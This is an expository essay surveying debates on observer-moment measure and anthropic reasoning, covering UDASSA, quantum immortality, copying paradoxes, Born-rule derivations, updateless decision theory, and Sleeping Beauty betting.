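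This deals well with the sofa, but it has drawbacks. Most people who think that minds are computations also think that the hardware makes no difference, but under Dai's formula it does. It is also odd for a mind to count for less just because there is noise around it, since the pattern itself is the same. Finney replied that this is no odder than favouring short programs. But he admitted that one could plausibly penalise program length, running time or the amount of output, and that no single system stands out.

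Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* applies the formula to a harder case, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone simulates your brain on encrypted data without ever decrypting it, and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer appears to turn random strings into other random strings. Rice argues that the simulated mind still has measure, because a program can find the key and use it to read the mind, though it needs extra bits to specify the key's location. Destroying the key makes little difference, because the program can get the key from a time when it existed. This doesn't work for a brick wall, because the universe never contained a key to a mind inside it.

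### UDASSA and its predictions

Finney's *UD + ASSA* (July 2005) combined these ideas into a theory now known as UDASSA. The name joins the universal distribution (UD) and the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), under which you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn from all observer-moments in proportion to measure. Finney supposed that only patterns of information exist, including numbers, programs, universes and observers, and that the universal distribution determines how much each counts.

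Under UDASSA, exact copies add measure. In Dai's example, another program of about the same length can find the mind on the second computer, so the mind's measure roughly doubles. The theory also gives usable weights in an infinite universe. Observers further from the point where addresses start need longer addresses, so their weights shrink and the total stays finite. That starting point plays the same role as the "preferred point" that Dai had defended to Bostrom.

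Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* connects measure to experience with a deliberately vague principle: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." This seems to imply that you are probably the number 3, which has a much shorter program than any person. Finney answered that we should compare ourselves only with patterns of a similar nature and complexity. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the universal distribution.

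*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) lists eight predictions. The laws of physics and the initial conditions should fit into a fairly short program, and no much simpler program should produce observers nearly as easily. The universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist, because doubling its size adds a bit to each address. There should not be vastly more aliens, conscious animals or future people than people alive now, or we should expect to be among them. We should almost never find ourselves in a freakish situation, such as being a million-year-old caveman.

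The laws we know look simple, but Finney already knew that when he made the prediction. His prediction about animals looks doubtful, because fish and insects vastly outnumber people, so it can only be right if few of them are conscious. His prediction about the size of the universe is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much space it takes for intelligent life to evolve even once.

### Why would big, slow minds count for more?

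A larger brain takes fewer bits to locate. If your brain were twice as long, wide and deep, it would fill eight times the volume, so its address would be three bits shorter and each of its moments would have eight times the measure. If it ran at half the speed, each moment would last twice as long, which would save another bit.

Another of Finney's eight predictions follows from this. If people learn to miniaturise minds or speed them up, we should be surprised to find ourselves as one of those minds. Suppose you upload your mind to a computer that takes up a millionth of the space and runs a million times faster. Finding one of your moments would then take about 40 more bits, so its measure would fall by a factor of about a trillion. Finney compared such an upload to taking a large chance of dying, and was inclined to accept this conclusion.

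The loss is smaller than it sounds because the fast mind has a million times as many moments in each year, which offsets the effect of speed. A million such computers would also fit in the space of one brain, and running that many copies would offset the effect of size. Finney acknowledged that the prediction fails if there are enough extra minds to compensate.

In 1999, Finney wondered whether someone who had a big brain on half their days should be puzzled to find themselves with a small one on the other days. Dai answered that you can't directly experience your measure, just as you couldn't tell if someone gradually replaced your neurons with chips that did the same job. Rice finds the effect of location even stranger than that of size, because the length of your address may change as you walk through a park, and your measure with it, without you feeling any more or less real.

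### Which machine should measure the programs?

These odd results depend on differences of 1 to 40 bits, so a different universal Turing machine could reverse them. The case against the counting program is much safer, because it depends on a difference of billions of bits.

Finney worried that even ordinary predictions might depend on the choice of machine. If one machine makes a coin more likely to land heads and another makes it more likely to land tails, they can't both be right. He hoped somebody would eventually find a machine that was obviously the basic one. Two months earlier, he had suggested that the choice might not matter because almost all computers agree about almost all universes, but he noticed that "almost all computers" already requires a measure over computers. Dai (2007) gave up the theory in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, partly because nobody knew what a justification for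 one particular machine would look like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the Universal Distribution*, gives an argument for favouring short programs on any machine. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. A similar limit applies to any other probability, however small, so sufficiently long programs must all be very improbable. This is correct but a weak constraint, because the probabilities can rise with length up to any finite length before they fall. The argument gives no reason for each extra bit to halve the weight, or for favouring the kind of machine that people usually have in mind, which resembles an ordinary programming language.

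The weights are also impossible to compute. To calculate a string's weight, we need to know which programs print it. Some programs run for millions of years without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. We can approximate the weight by running more programs for longer and adding each one's share when it prints the string. The estimate never decreases and approaches the true value, but we can't tell how close it is. Finney found this good enough at first, but later worried that if measure affects what we experience, we are experiencing the results of an uncomputable formula. Christopher Maloney, another member of the list, had already argued in 1999 that probabilities can exist without anyone or anything computing them. That seems right, but it doesn't help people who want to use the weights.

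### What if something uncomputable exists?

UDASSA also gives zero weight to any universe that a computer can't generate. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling black boxes that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Scientists test a free sample, and it passes every test. But an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud reasons by UDASSA, so it insists that the box has only been lucky, and would do so however many tests the box passed. Dai thought people would eventually believe the aliens, and that UDASSA therefore fails to capture how we learn from experience.

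The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a finite mind can never distinguish an uncomputable box from one that it merely lacks the resources to compute. His colleague Moshe Looks suggested that the AI could believe in a box that works for all programs up to some size S. Dai answered that the AI would give this a probability of only about 2^(−S), because the answers for those programs contain about S bits of information that no shorter program can produce. Even after we confirm that the box works up to size S, the AI gives only a 2^(−100) chance that it works for programs 100 bits longer, while a person would probably expect it to. This answers Goertzel well because the AI and the person disagree about a finite test.

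A more powerful kind of computer doesn't solve the problem, because a still more powerful one would always get zero weight. Dai had also tried measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory, which covers far more of mathematics but still rules out a device that could decide every statement of set theory.

Finney at first sided with the AI. He wrote that if we accept the universal distribution, the aliens must be tricking us, and imagining that they aren't is like imagining a formula that is both true and false. A day later he was less sure, and wrote that we should not make the universal distribution the foundation of everything unless we are certain that such boxes can't exist. His second answer is better, because nobody has shown that physics must be computable.

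### Does the shortest program contain a world?

A month after his essay on the universal distribution, Carlsmith questioned an assumption behind most of UDASSA's results. Its supporters assume that the shortest program for your experience has two parts, one that simulates a world and one that extracts your observations from it. Carlsmith calls these the world and the claw. Finney had written only that he strongly suspected the shortest program had roughly this form. His estimates show that a program that simulates a world is far shorter than one that writes the experience out, but they don't rule out an even shorter program of another kind.

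The two parts could also share bits. If the program for our physics is a string s, a very short claw could use s as an address and go to that place. If this took 20 bits instead of 340, whoever lived there would get 2^320 times the usual weight, just because their address happened to match the physics program. Carlsmith concluded that we have little idea what UDASSA implies, and that claims such as "minds on computers with thicker wires count for more" are close to guesswork.

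Carlsmith grants that weighting observer-moments by program length handles infinite universes better than rival approaches do. But it can do so only by giving people unequal weights. If several people are having exactly your experiences, you are more likely to be one whose location is simpler to describe. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism" and finds it hard to accept.

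## What should an observer expect across copies and quantum branches?

UDASSA's weights measure how much each observer-moment counts, but they don't link one moment to another. So even if we accept the weights, we can't predict from them what you will experience next. Your next breath and a stranger's may have equal weight, yet you expect to feel only your own.

The everything-list split over how to fill this gap. The ASSA is about your present observer-moment, while the relative self-selection assumption (RSSA) is about your next one, which you treat as a random draw from only the observer-moments that continue your present one. By July 2000, Mallah was writing of two "long-opposed camps, the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)".

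Standish pointed out in 2005 that an absolute measure on moments is consistent with a relative measure on the steps between them, but he held that the ASSA and RSSA conflict as rules for reasoning. Under the RSSA, the absolute measure applies only once, at birth, and relative measures determine everything afterwards. Mazer suggested using the ASSA for the current moment and the RSSA for the next, though he saw that this may sound like nonsense, because the next moment becomes the current one when you reach it.

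### Do you always survive?

The two rules disagree most sharply about death. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Suppose a quantum event each year kills you in half your branches, by measure. Under the RSSA, only the survivors continue your experience, so you should expect to survive this year and every year after it, an idea called quantum immortality.

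Under the ASSA, branches without you matter because they leave fewer of your moments to be drawn. If your first year has measure 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the total is 2. The years from the twentieth split onwards add up to about 2 × 2^(−20), so the chance of finding yourself there is about one in a million. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Marchal agreed that the RSSA formally implies immortality and that the ASSA does not.

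Your present age can't settle the question. An ordinary age is likely under the ASSA, but it also fits the RSSA, because everyone starts at birth under that assumption and even an immortal passes through the ordinary ages first.

Supporters of many-worlds still disagree about what an observer should expect. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, calls the two sides immortalists and mortalists. Tegmark, an immortalist, argues that you can only ever be in a branch where you are alive. The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace think you should expect the same as someone in a single world governed by chance. The immortalists' argument works only if you ignore the branches where you die when calculating probabilities. If having no further experience counts as a possible outcome, your chance of surviving each year is 1/2.

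### Giving up the flow of consciousness

Finney and Dai had discussed the underlying problem in January 1999. Dai compared being a random observer to being dealt a hand of cards. Once you have seen your hand, the odds of getting it don't help you play, but they do help explain why you hold it. Finney replied that we can play many hands but seem to live only once. He also couldn't make sense of a consciousness that spends an instant in Hal Finney, then jumps to a slave in ancient Rome, then to an alien. He asked whether he would notice spending more time in an instant if a detailed X-ray of his brain briefly raised his measure by copying its state.

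Dai couldn't make sense of the jumping either, and concluded that consciousness neither jumps nor flows. "Your consciousness dwells here in Hal Finney, 1999, period." Finney had asked what he should expect to experience as his measure fell with time, and Dai saw three possible answers:

- If consciousness doesn't flow, expect exactly what you are experiencing right now.
- If it flows and most threads end in unconsciousness, expect nothing.
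- If it flows and no thread ever ends, expect immortality.

Dai guessed that most people would like the third answer best, but preferred the first because it is the simplest. The first answer is also the least useful to someone who wants to know what to expect tomorrow, such as a person deciding whether to board a plane. Dai also considered keeping the flow of consciousness and giving up on explaining why you are who you are.

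### Copying the copy

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, Dai gave a case in which leaving out the links between moments changes the answer. Someone copies you at noon, then copies the copy at one o'clock. Afterwards, three people remember being you that morning. Before noon, what chance should you have given to being the original that afternoon?

The first copying seems to give you a 1/2 chance of remaining the original, and the second doesn't involve the original, so the chance should still be 1/2. But in the afternoon you have three equally good continuations, and only one is the original, which suggests 1/3.

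UDASSA gives the three people roughly equal measure. Adding the RSSA doesn't produce a single answer, because applying it once, from the morning to the afternoon, gives 1/3, while applying it twice, with a stop at half past twelve, gives 1/2. The answers differ because the second copying doubles the total measure on the copy's side. If copying divided measure instead of adding to it, the three people would have 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the measure, and both methods would give 1/2.

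Dai concluded that, for a strict believer in UDASSA, there is no such thing as "remaining me" or "becoming my copy". Such a believer has to make choices using the measures of observer-moments, without linking the moments together.

### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) turns the same problem into a way to win the lottery. Suppose you are a computer program holding a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a quantum lottery. You pause yourself before the draw. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If copies add measure, the winning branch briefly counts a thousand times as much as the losing ones (10^(−9) × 10^12 = 1,000), so you should be about 99.9% sure of waking up as a winner.

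Yudkowsky listed five possible responses, and was not satisfied with any of them:

- Accept that the trick works, so people can steer their own experience by copying themselves.
- Expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This was Bostrom's suggestion, and it breaks the usual rules for combining probabilities.
- Deny that you can expect to be yourself in five seconds, rather than Britney Spears.
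- Deny that copies add measure.
- Look to quantum mechanics, where splitting and merging never change the total measure.

The third response is close to Dai's view from 1999, and it weakens the trick. Suppose your life after the draw lasts 50 years, or 1.6 billion seconds. The ten winning seconds count for as much as 10,000 ordinary seconds, less than one part in 100,000 of the total. But someone about to hear the result wants to know what to expect in the next ten seconds, not on average over 50 years.

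The fourth response has trouble with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random particles, complete with false memories. In a large enough universe, every possible experience occurs in some such brain. If the number of copies makes no difference, these brains' chaotic experiences count as much as ordinary ones. Denying that copies add measure may also fail to stop the trick, because the trillion copies could each see a slightly different scene, then forget the difference before merging.

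The fifth response explains why nobody can win a lottery by quantum branching. If the winning branch splits into a trillion, each new branch gets a trillionth of its measure. But computers don't work like this, because adding processors doesn't take measure from anywhere else. Yudkowsky didn't see what rule could govern them.

In the comments, Dai described anticipation as an evolutionary adaptation that will become harmful once people can copy and merge minds. By then he favoured updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses actions without using anticipation. But people's preferences depend on what they anticipate. For example, someone who is going to be tortured in an hour might want to first make many copies of themselves who will escape, so as to expect less pain. Dai had no way to translate such preferences into the theory. When asked again twelve years later, he was not aware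 of any significant progress.

### Why not count branches?

Quantum mechanics gives each branch an amplitude, which is a complex number. By the Born rule, the squared size of the amplitude is the probability of that branch's outcome. If a measurement has two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the sizes of their amplitudes are the square roots, about 0.95 and 0.32.

To find an observer after the measurement, a UDASSA program has to specify the branch. Specifying an outcome with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so different rules for weighting branches correspond to different costs:

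| Rule | Chances of the two outcomes | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Count each branch once | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Weight by the size of the amplitude | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.4 and 2 |
| Weight by the squared size (Born rule) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.15 and 3.3 |

Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so a fractional difference such as 0.15 bits makes sense as an average over many measurements. Under the Born rule, the outcomes of 1,000 measurements take about 470 bits to specify, rather than 1,000.

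Experiments rule out the first two rows, since about 900 of the 1,000 measurements give the first outcome. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace 2026) describes another problem with counting branches. Describing the same events in finer detail can turn 100 branches into 10,000, so there isn't even an approximate number of branches. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), the physicist Bryce DeWitt proposed branch counting in 1970 and Adrian Kent, among others, discredited it. Simon Saunders has since revived it in a form that gives equal probability only to branches with equal amplitudes.

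Of the three rules, only the squared size keeps an outcome's total weight the same when its branch later splits. Suppose the less likely branch splits into 100 equal parts. Counting branches then favours the less likely outcome by 100 to 1. The sizes of its amplitudes add up to about 3.2, against 0.95 for the other outcome, but their squares still add up to 0.1. This is a good reason to use squares if later splits shouldn't affect the chance of an earlier outcome, though it doesn't explain why they shouldn't.

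### Too many branches to search

Finney's estimate of 1,000 bits for finding an observer-moment assumed a single history. In 2005, he returned to an objection he credited to Dai. If the universe splits every nanosecond, it has split about 4 × 10^26 times since the Big Bang, and recording which way each split went takes at least that many bits. Writing out a one-gigabyte observer-moment directly takes only 8 billion bits. A many-worlds universe would therefore contribute almost nothing to your measure.

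Finney considered two solutions and found neither very attractive. The first was that our existence may be far more inevitable than it seems, with most branches containing the same people, down to the members of the list. The second was that most of our measure may come from universes in which each quantum event has only one outcome. Finney thought the program for such a universe could be short only if its randomness came from a pseudorandom generator, which would mean that a short seed had fixed all of history before the Big Bang. He also knew of no coherent alternative to many-worlds.

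A better reply is that the program doesn't have to specify every split. Suppose there have been n two-way splits, and your observer-moment would be the same whichever way k of them went. Then 2^k branches contain it, each with an address of n bits, and together they contribute

2^k × 2^(−n) = 2^(−(n−k)).

Only the splits that affect your observer-moment add to the length of its description, and most splits happen far away and leave no trace in your brain. Dai had used the same arithmetic to defend true randomness against the Speed Prior, so it also removes the need for a pseudorandom generator. Finney had allowed that we needn't specify the exact branch, but thought this would help only if different branches often converged on the same observers. The branches don't have to converge if the splits between them never affected those observers.

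This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't restore the estimate of 1,000 bits. Your brain contains traces of many random events, from your conception to the noise in your neurons, and the program has to specify those that make a difference. When Paul Christiano independently arrived at UDASSA in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), a reader compared the problem to the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, so that giving a book's location takes as much information as writing it out. The comparison overstates the information needed, because physics produces orderly brains far more often than random ones, but nobody has calculated how many bits that saves.

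### Does anything here derive the Born rule?

Adding up branches doesn't explain why a branch's weight should be the square of its amplitude's size. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Born Probabilities*, called this an open problem and asked what the probabilities are probabilities of, since every outcome occurs. The squaring is also odd because every other rule in quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a sum of states evolves into the sum of what each state would become on its own.

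Yudkowsky's favourite candidate for explaining the Born rule came from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2003) that the rule can be derived by counting worlds, without new physics. Branches never separate completely. On Hanson's account, stray amplitude from large worlds disrupts, or "mangles", very small ones, so observers survive only in worlds above a certain size. The Born rule follows if the cutoff falls around the median of the total measure. The result depends mostly on this assumption, and Yudkowsky wanted someone to derive it from first principles. The theory also seems to predict that we should find ourselves in a world that has split unusually few times. It also needs a definite number of worlds to count, and Wallace denies that there is one.

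Christiano hoped to calculate the answer. Once a program has described the whole quantum state, there may be many ways to pick out a given observer-moment from it. If their number is proportional to the squared size of the part of the state that contains the observer-moment, UDASSA predicts the Born rule. He thought this would be easy to prove or refute for any particular method of picking them out, and promised to report back. One reader's suggestion, that each split adds one bit to the program, is the first row of the table and gives the wrong answer whenever the outcomes aren't equally likely.

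Later in 2011, Christiano compared two programs that pick a branch at random, one using squared sizes and the other using plain sizes. Our observations fit the first program, and it is mathematically neater because the squares always add up to the same total. He concluded that the choice between them is no more mysterious than that of any other law of physics. That is reasonable, but it doesn't derive the squaring rule, since the program that finds the observer already contains it. Randall (2014) argues in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability* that the published derivations are not strict logical proofs either, because they depend on assumptions about human observers.

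Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch ask how someone should bet before a measurement if every outcome will occur, and derive the Born rule from principles of rationality. One of Wallace's principles, that a rational person doesn't care about branching in itself, rules out branch counting. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Mallah (2008) called the argument unsatisfactory and preferred to start from computation.

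Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll consider the moment after the branches have split but before you have seen the result, when you don't know which branch you are in. Their main assumption is that changing only the environment shouldn't change the probabilities you give to the outcomes. By symmetry, branches with equal amplitudes then get equal probabilities. Suppose two outcomes have squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1. A change to the environment can split the first branch into nine, making ten branches with equal amplitudes. Nine of them show the first outcome, so its probability is 0.9. Since only the environment changed, its probability was also 0.9 before that change.

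Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that no such derivation can work. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, that 43% is not a probability until somebody picks a marble. Likewise, we can't use a dartboard's symmetry to predict where a dart will land unless we know something about how people throw. In the many-worlds picture, nothing picks a branch, so symmetries can't determine what to believe. Principles of rationality don't help either. We would normally justify them by saying that people who follow them will probably succeed, but the derivation is supposed to explain what "probably" means here.

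Adlam and Barandes are right that the probabilities don't follow from the physics alone. But a theory with only one world also needs an extra premise, linking objective chances to what people should believe, and Wallace thinks people may be able to derive this link from much weaker assumptions in many-worlds. Adlam and Barandes also object to adding the Born rule as an axiom, because branches are not among the basic ingredients of many-worlds. UDASSA avoids that objection by attaching its weights to observer-moments, which it treats as basic. It still has the problem of the marbles, because nothing picks your observer-moment either, and the ASSA is just the assumption that you should reason as if something did.

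### Starting from what comes next

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) starts with the missing link between moments. He describes an observer's current state, including memories, as a string of bits, and doesn't assume that there is an external world. His one postulate is that a version of the universal distribution gives the chance of each possible next state, given the present one. A continuation is likelier if it is easier to compress, given what came before. He proves that observers will then typically see what looks like an external world with simple, probabilistic laws.

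This resembles the RSSA, but the links between moments come from the theory itself. The latest version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), identifies an observer with a pattern, not with any particular copy of it. You should therefore never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. It also seems to follow that a trillion identical copies can't help you win the lottery, because they are all in the same state.

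The theory also implies a kind of immortality, and Müller expects that shutting down a simulation generally doesn't end the lives of those inside it. But the postulates already include the assumption that every state has a next one, which rules out an end to experience. Someone who thinks death ends experience would reject that assumption.

Müller hasn't derived the Born rule. He has a preliminary proof that some quantum effects can arise in his theory, including correlations between distant measurements that are too strong for ordinary common causes to explain. He says the proof still rests on too many assumptions. The simplest version of the theory also requires an observer's state to grow by one bit at a time, so observers can never truly forget anything. Müller is now trying to remove that restriction while keeping his proof that observers will seem to live in a lawful world.

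## Is measure a fact about the world or a statement of what one cares about?

The ASSA and the RSSA both treat you as a random draw from some set of observer-moments. Drawing conclusions from being one observer among many is called anthropic reasoning. It requires deciding who belongs in the set, and it is unclear whether to include, for example, people who never think about such questions.

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, suggested doing without the random draw. He imagined an oracle, a machine with no conscious experience that answers questions so as to promote some goal, such as social welfare. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every copy of itself that has significant measure and is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all the copies gave that answer. It then picks the answer with the best results,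 without having to determine which copy it is.

People could decide in the same way. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed, and you have indistinguishable copies in both the worlds with heads and the worlds with tails. You can compare what happens if all the copies accept with what happens if they all refuse.

Mallah replied that this still requires measure, because the oracle ignores copies with insignificant measure and a bettor needs to know whether heads or tails has more. He also thought that any reasonable goal depends on the measure of conscious thoughts. Dai answered that people can care about anything in the whole structure of computation. For example, they can consistently care less about minds in simulations than about minds in their own world. Mallah was right that comparing results across worlds requires weights, but those weights could come from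 the goal instead of from the worlds.

### A bet between two universes

Dai took that step ten months later. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, supposes that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment, which has a different outcome in each. Before the experiment, someone offers you a bet that wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth

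0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8,

so you should take it. But to someone who cares only about B, the bet is worth −$10. Measure affects the decision only if it is part of your utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much you want them, and Dai saw no reason why it has to be.

Finney replied that measure is more than a label on a universe, because it determines what we are likely to experience. He argued that someone in a single universe could also choose to care only about an outcome with a 10% chance, but this would usually turn out badly. Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such people in a single universe but not in a multiverse, where they would do well in B, Finney would do badly there, and Finney would do well in A. Finney thought measure breaks this symmetry, because each of us is more likely to encounter a world of high measure.

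Finney admitted that a programmer who simulates two worlds can't change what their inhabitants experience by labelling one 0.9 and the other 0.1. He thought running the first world nine times as often would probably work. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much about that world.

Dai therefore proposed that all possible universes exist, but that there is no objective measure over them. A measure only describes how much someone cares about each universe. On this view, nobody can be right or wrong about the Speed Prior, but people who care about universes in proportion to it should act as if large-scale quantum computing were impossible.

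Finney's objection is strongest for people who want to know what they will experience next, because Dai's proposal doesn't predict it. Dai thought we should choose actions for their effects on the world, not on our own experience, since otherwise we would all just re-run simulations of our favourite experiences. He also noted that people write wills, although they will never see the results.

### Ninety extra copies

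*"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* reposts Dai's 2007 argument against the ASSA, which gives a case where the measure of your experience is a bad guide to action. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will never let you out, but will support your family if you win a game. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 extra copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0.

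Suppose there are ten equally weighted universes, one for each side of the die. The universe with the 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. Under the ASSA, you should be 91% sure that the die landed on 0. But all the copies give the same answer, so guessing "yes" supports your family in one universe, while guessing "no" supports them in nine. Dai would therefore guess "no".

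One reader objected that 91% could still be the right probability, because your family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. That is true, so the example doesn't refute the ASSA as a rule about belief, but it does show that you can choose well without using that belief. Dai concluded that we no longer need an objective measure to draw observers from, only weights for the outcomes we can affect, and that these weights can be subjective.

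### Updateless decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned the oracle into a general rule, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program that receives an input, containing all its memories and observations, and has to choose an output. It does this in four steps:

1. Start with a list of the possible worlds you care about, each described as a program, and with preferences about how they run.
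2. Find every place where these programs run your decision procedure on your present input.
3. For each possible output, estimate how all the programs would run if your procedure gave that output.
4. Give the output with the best expected results.

The agent never discards a world because its observations seem to rule it out. This matters in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Suppose you see heads. If you consider only worlds with heads, paying just loses $100. Under UDT, the worlds with tails still count, so if Omega predicts perfectly, paying is worth

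1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950.

In more ordinary cases, UDT gives the same results as updating. Suppose the agent has to forecast each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. After seeing one red ball, it should give another red a probability of 4/9, because that forecast only matters in worlds where the first ball was red.

Under the original rule, an agent chose each output separately, which can fail when copies need to coordinate. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Two copies that reason the same way might both choose A. In a later version of UDT, the agent therefore chooses a whole policy, such as "A if I am number 1, otherwise B".

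Measure enters UDT in the first step. If what you want in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, your preferences can be written as a weight for each world and a utility for each way it could run. Dai suggested including all mathematical structures by default. He left two large problems open: how to reason about mathematical facts you haven't worked out, and how to translate human wishes into preferences about programs.

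When Christiano rediscovered UDASSA in 2011, Dai commented on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* that UDASSA had been his main approach "until I gave it up in favor of UDT." Dai had already given up UDASSA by 2007, two years before he published UDT.

### Four readings of probability

Later in 2009, Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* listed four interpretations that he had considered or held at various times.

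| What the weights represent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about which single world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless. |
| Beliefs about which of many real worlds you are in | Before you observe anything, no world seems likelier than another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we have no information about how reality is distributed. |
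| How much you care about each world | The weights still seem arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be. |

LessWrong's half-joking name for the third kind of weight is "reality fluid". Dai thought arbitrariness was the main problem with all four interpretations. The starting weights should represent total ignorance, but even the universal distribution depends on which universal Turing machine someone chose. He leaned towards the caring interpretation because it tolerates arbitrariness best. This argument is modest because it moves the problem into ethics without solving it, and Dai acknowledged that it may never be solved there.

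The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already proposed a caring measure for quantum branches in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (2004). She argued that people who know every outcome will occur have nothing to be uncertain about, and that the weights in their decisions describe how much they care about what happens in each future branch. Deutsch tried to restore uncertainty by supposing that infinitely many identical universes exist before a measurement, so observers can wonder which outcome theirs will have. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) calls Deutsch's measure on these universes ad hoc because he chose it to match the Born rule.

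Greaves allows less freedom than Dai does, because principles of rationality are supposed to make people care about branches in proportion to the Born rule. Dai has no similar principles for comparing universes with different laws.

Scott Garrabrant's *Preferences without Existence* (2014) drops even the claim that all the worlds exist. Garrabrant cares about possible worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws, without calling any of them real. Matolcsi notes in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) that this basically recovers the universal prior.

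In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya (2014) resisted such a strong preference for simplicity. Dai noted in a comment there that the original motivation for the universal prior was not mainly that it is the right prior. Its best support is the theorem that its predictions converge on those of any computable measure. This is a good reason to use it if there is a true measure to discover, but not if the weights only describe what we care about.

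### Does this license wishful thinking?

If the weights are up to us, it seems we could choose pleasant ones. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggested a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything happens to go their way. The reply was that people don't adopt this prior for the same reason they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. They already care about other worlds and want to make those better. If the commenter became convinced that all worlds are real but still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, perhaps they already care more about simple worlds.

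The first part of this reply works, because adopting new weights because they are pleasant is itself a choice, and by your present weights it is usually a bad one. The second part is weaker, since people may refuse the tickets simply because they expect to lose. The commenter had tried wishing for things when younger and experienced failure. The reply also gives no argument against someone who really does care only about worlds where they win.

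We can't settle the question by watching how people choose, because different combinations of weights and utilities lead to the same choices. In Dai's bet, we could give each universe a weight of 0.5 and say that a dollar is worth 1.8 units of utility in A and 0.2 in B. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, as before.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out in 2009 that the same preferences can be split into probability and utility in different ways. One way is to multiply each world's weight by 1 plus its utility, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and divide each utility by that same factor:

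| World | Original weight and utility | New weight and utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 and 0 | 1/6 and 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 and 2 | 1/2 and 2/3 |

With the original numbers, learning that you are in world 2 is as good as learning that you are in either 1 or 3, since the average of 0 and 2 is 1. With the new numbers, world 2 is worth 1/2, and the weighted average for the other two is (1/6 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3) ÷ (1/6 + 1/2), which is also 1/2. Every other comparison of this kind also gives the same result with both sets of numbers.

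The new weights look more optimistic, but they don't change any choices, because the utilities change to compensate. So people with fixed preferences gain nothing by redescribing them. If we insist that a dollar is worth the same in both of Dai's universes, the weights have to be 0.9 and 0.1 again. But then we need a way to compare value across universes without relying on choices.

### What should Sleeping Beauty bet?

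The difference between belief and caring matters in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes up, how likely should she think heads is? Some people answer 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

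Under UDASSA, the chance of heads depends on program length. If all three awakenings take equally long programs to find, they have equal measure, and the chance of heads is 1/3. If instead one bit specifies heads or tails, and after tails another bit specifies the first or second awakening, the measures are in the ratio 2:1:1, and the chance of heads is 1/2. Rice's *UDASSA* page leaves open which is correct. It also suggests a third possibility, that the three awakenings are one observer-moment if they feel exactly the same, in which case UDASSA gives that observer-moment's measure but no probability of heads.

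David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) asks instead what Beauty should bet. Suppose she can take a bet at each awakening that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she always takes it, she wins $2 on heads and loses $2 in total on tails, because she wakes twice. She breaks even on average, so her betting odds imply a probability of 1/3 for heads.

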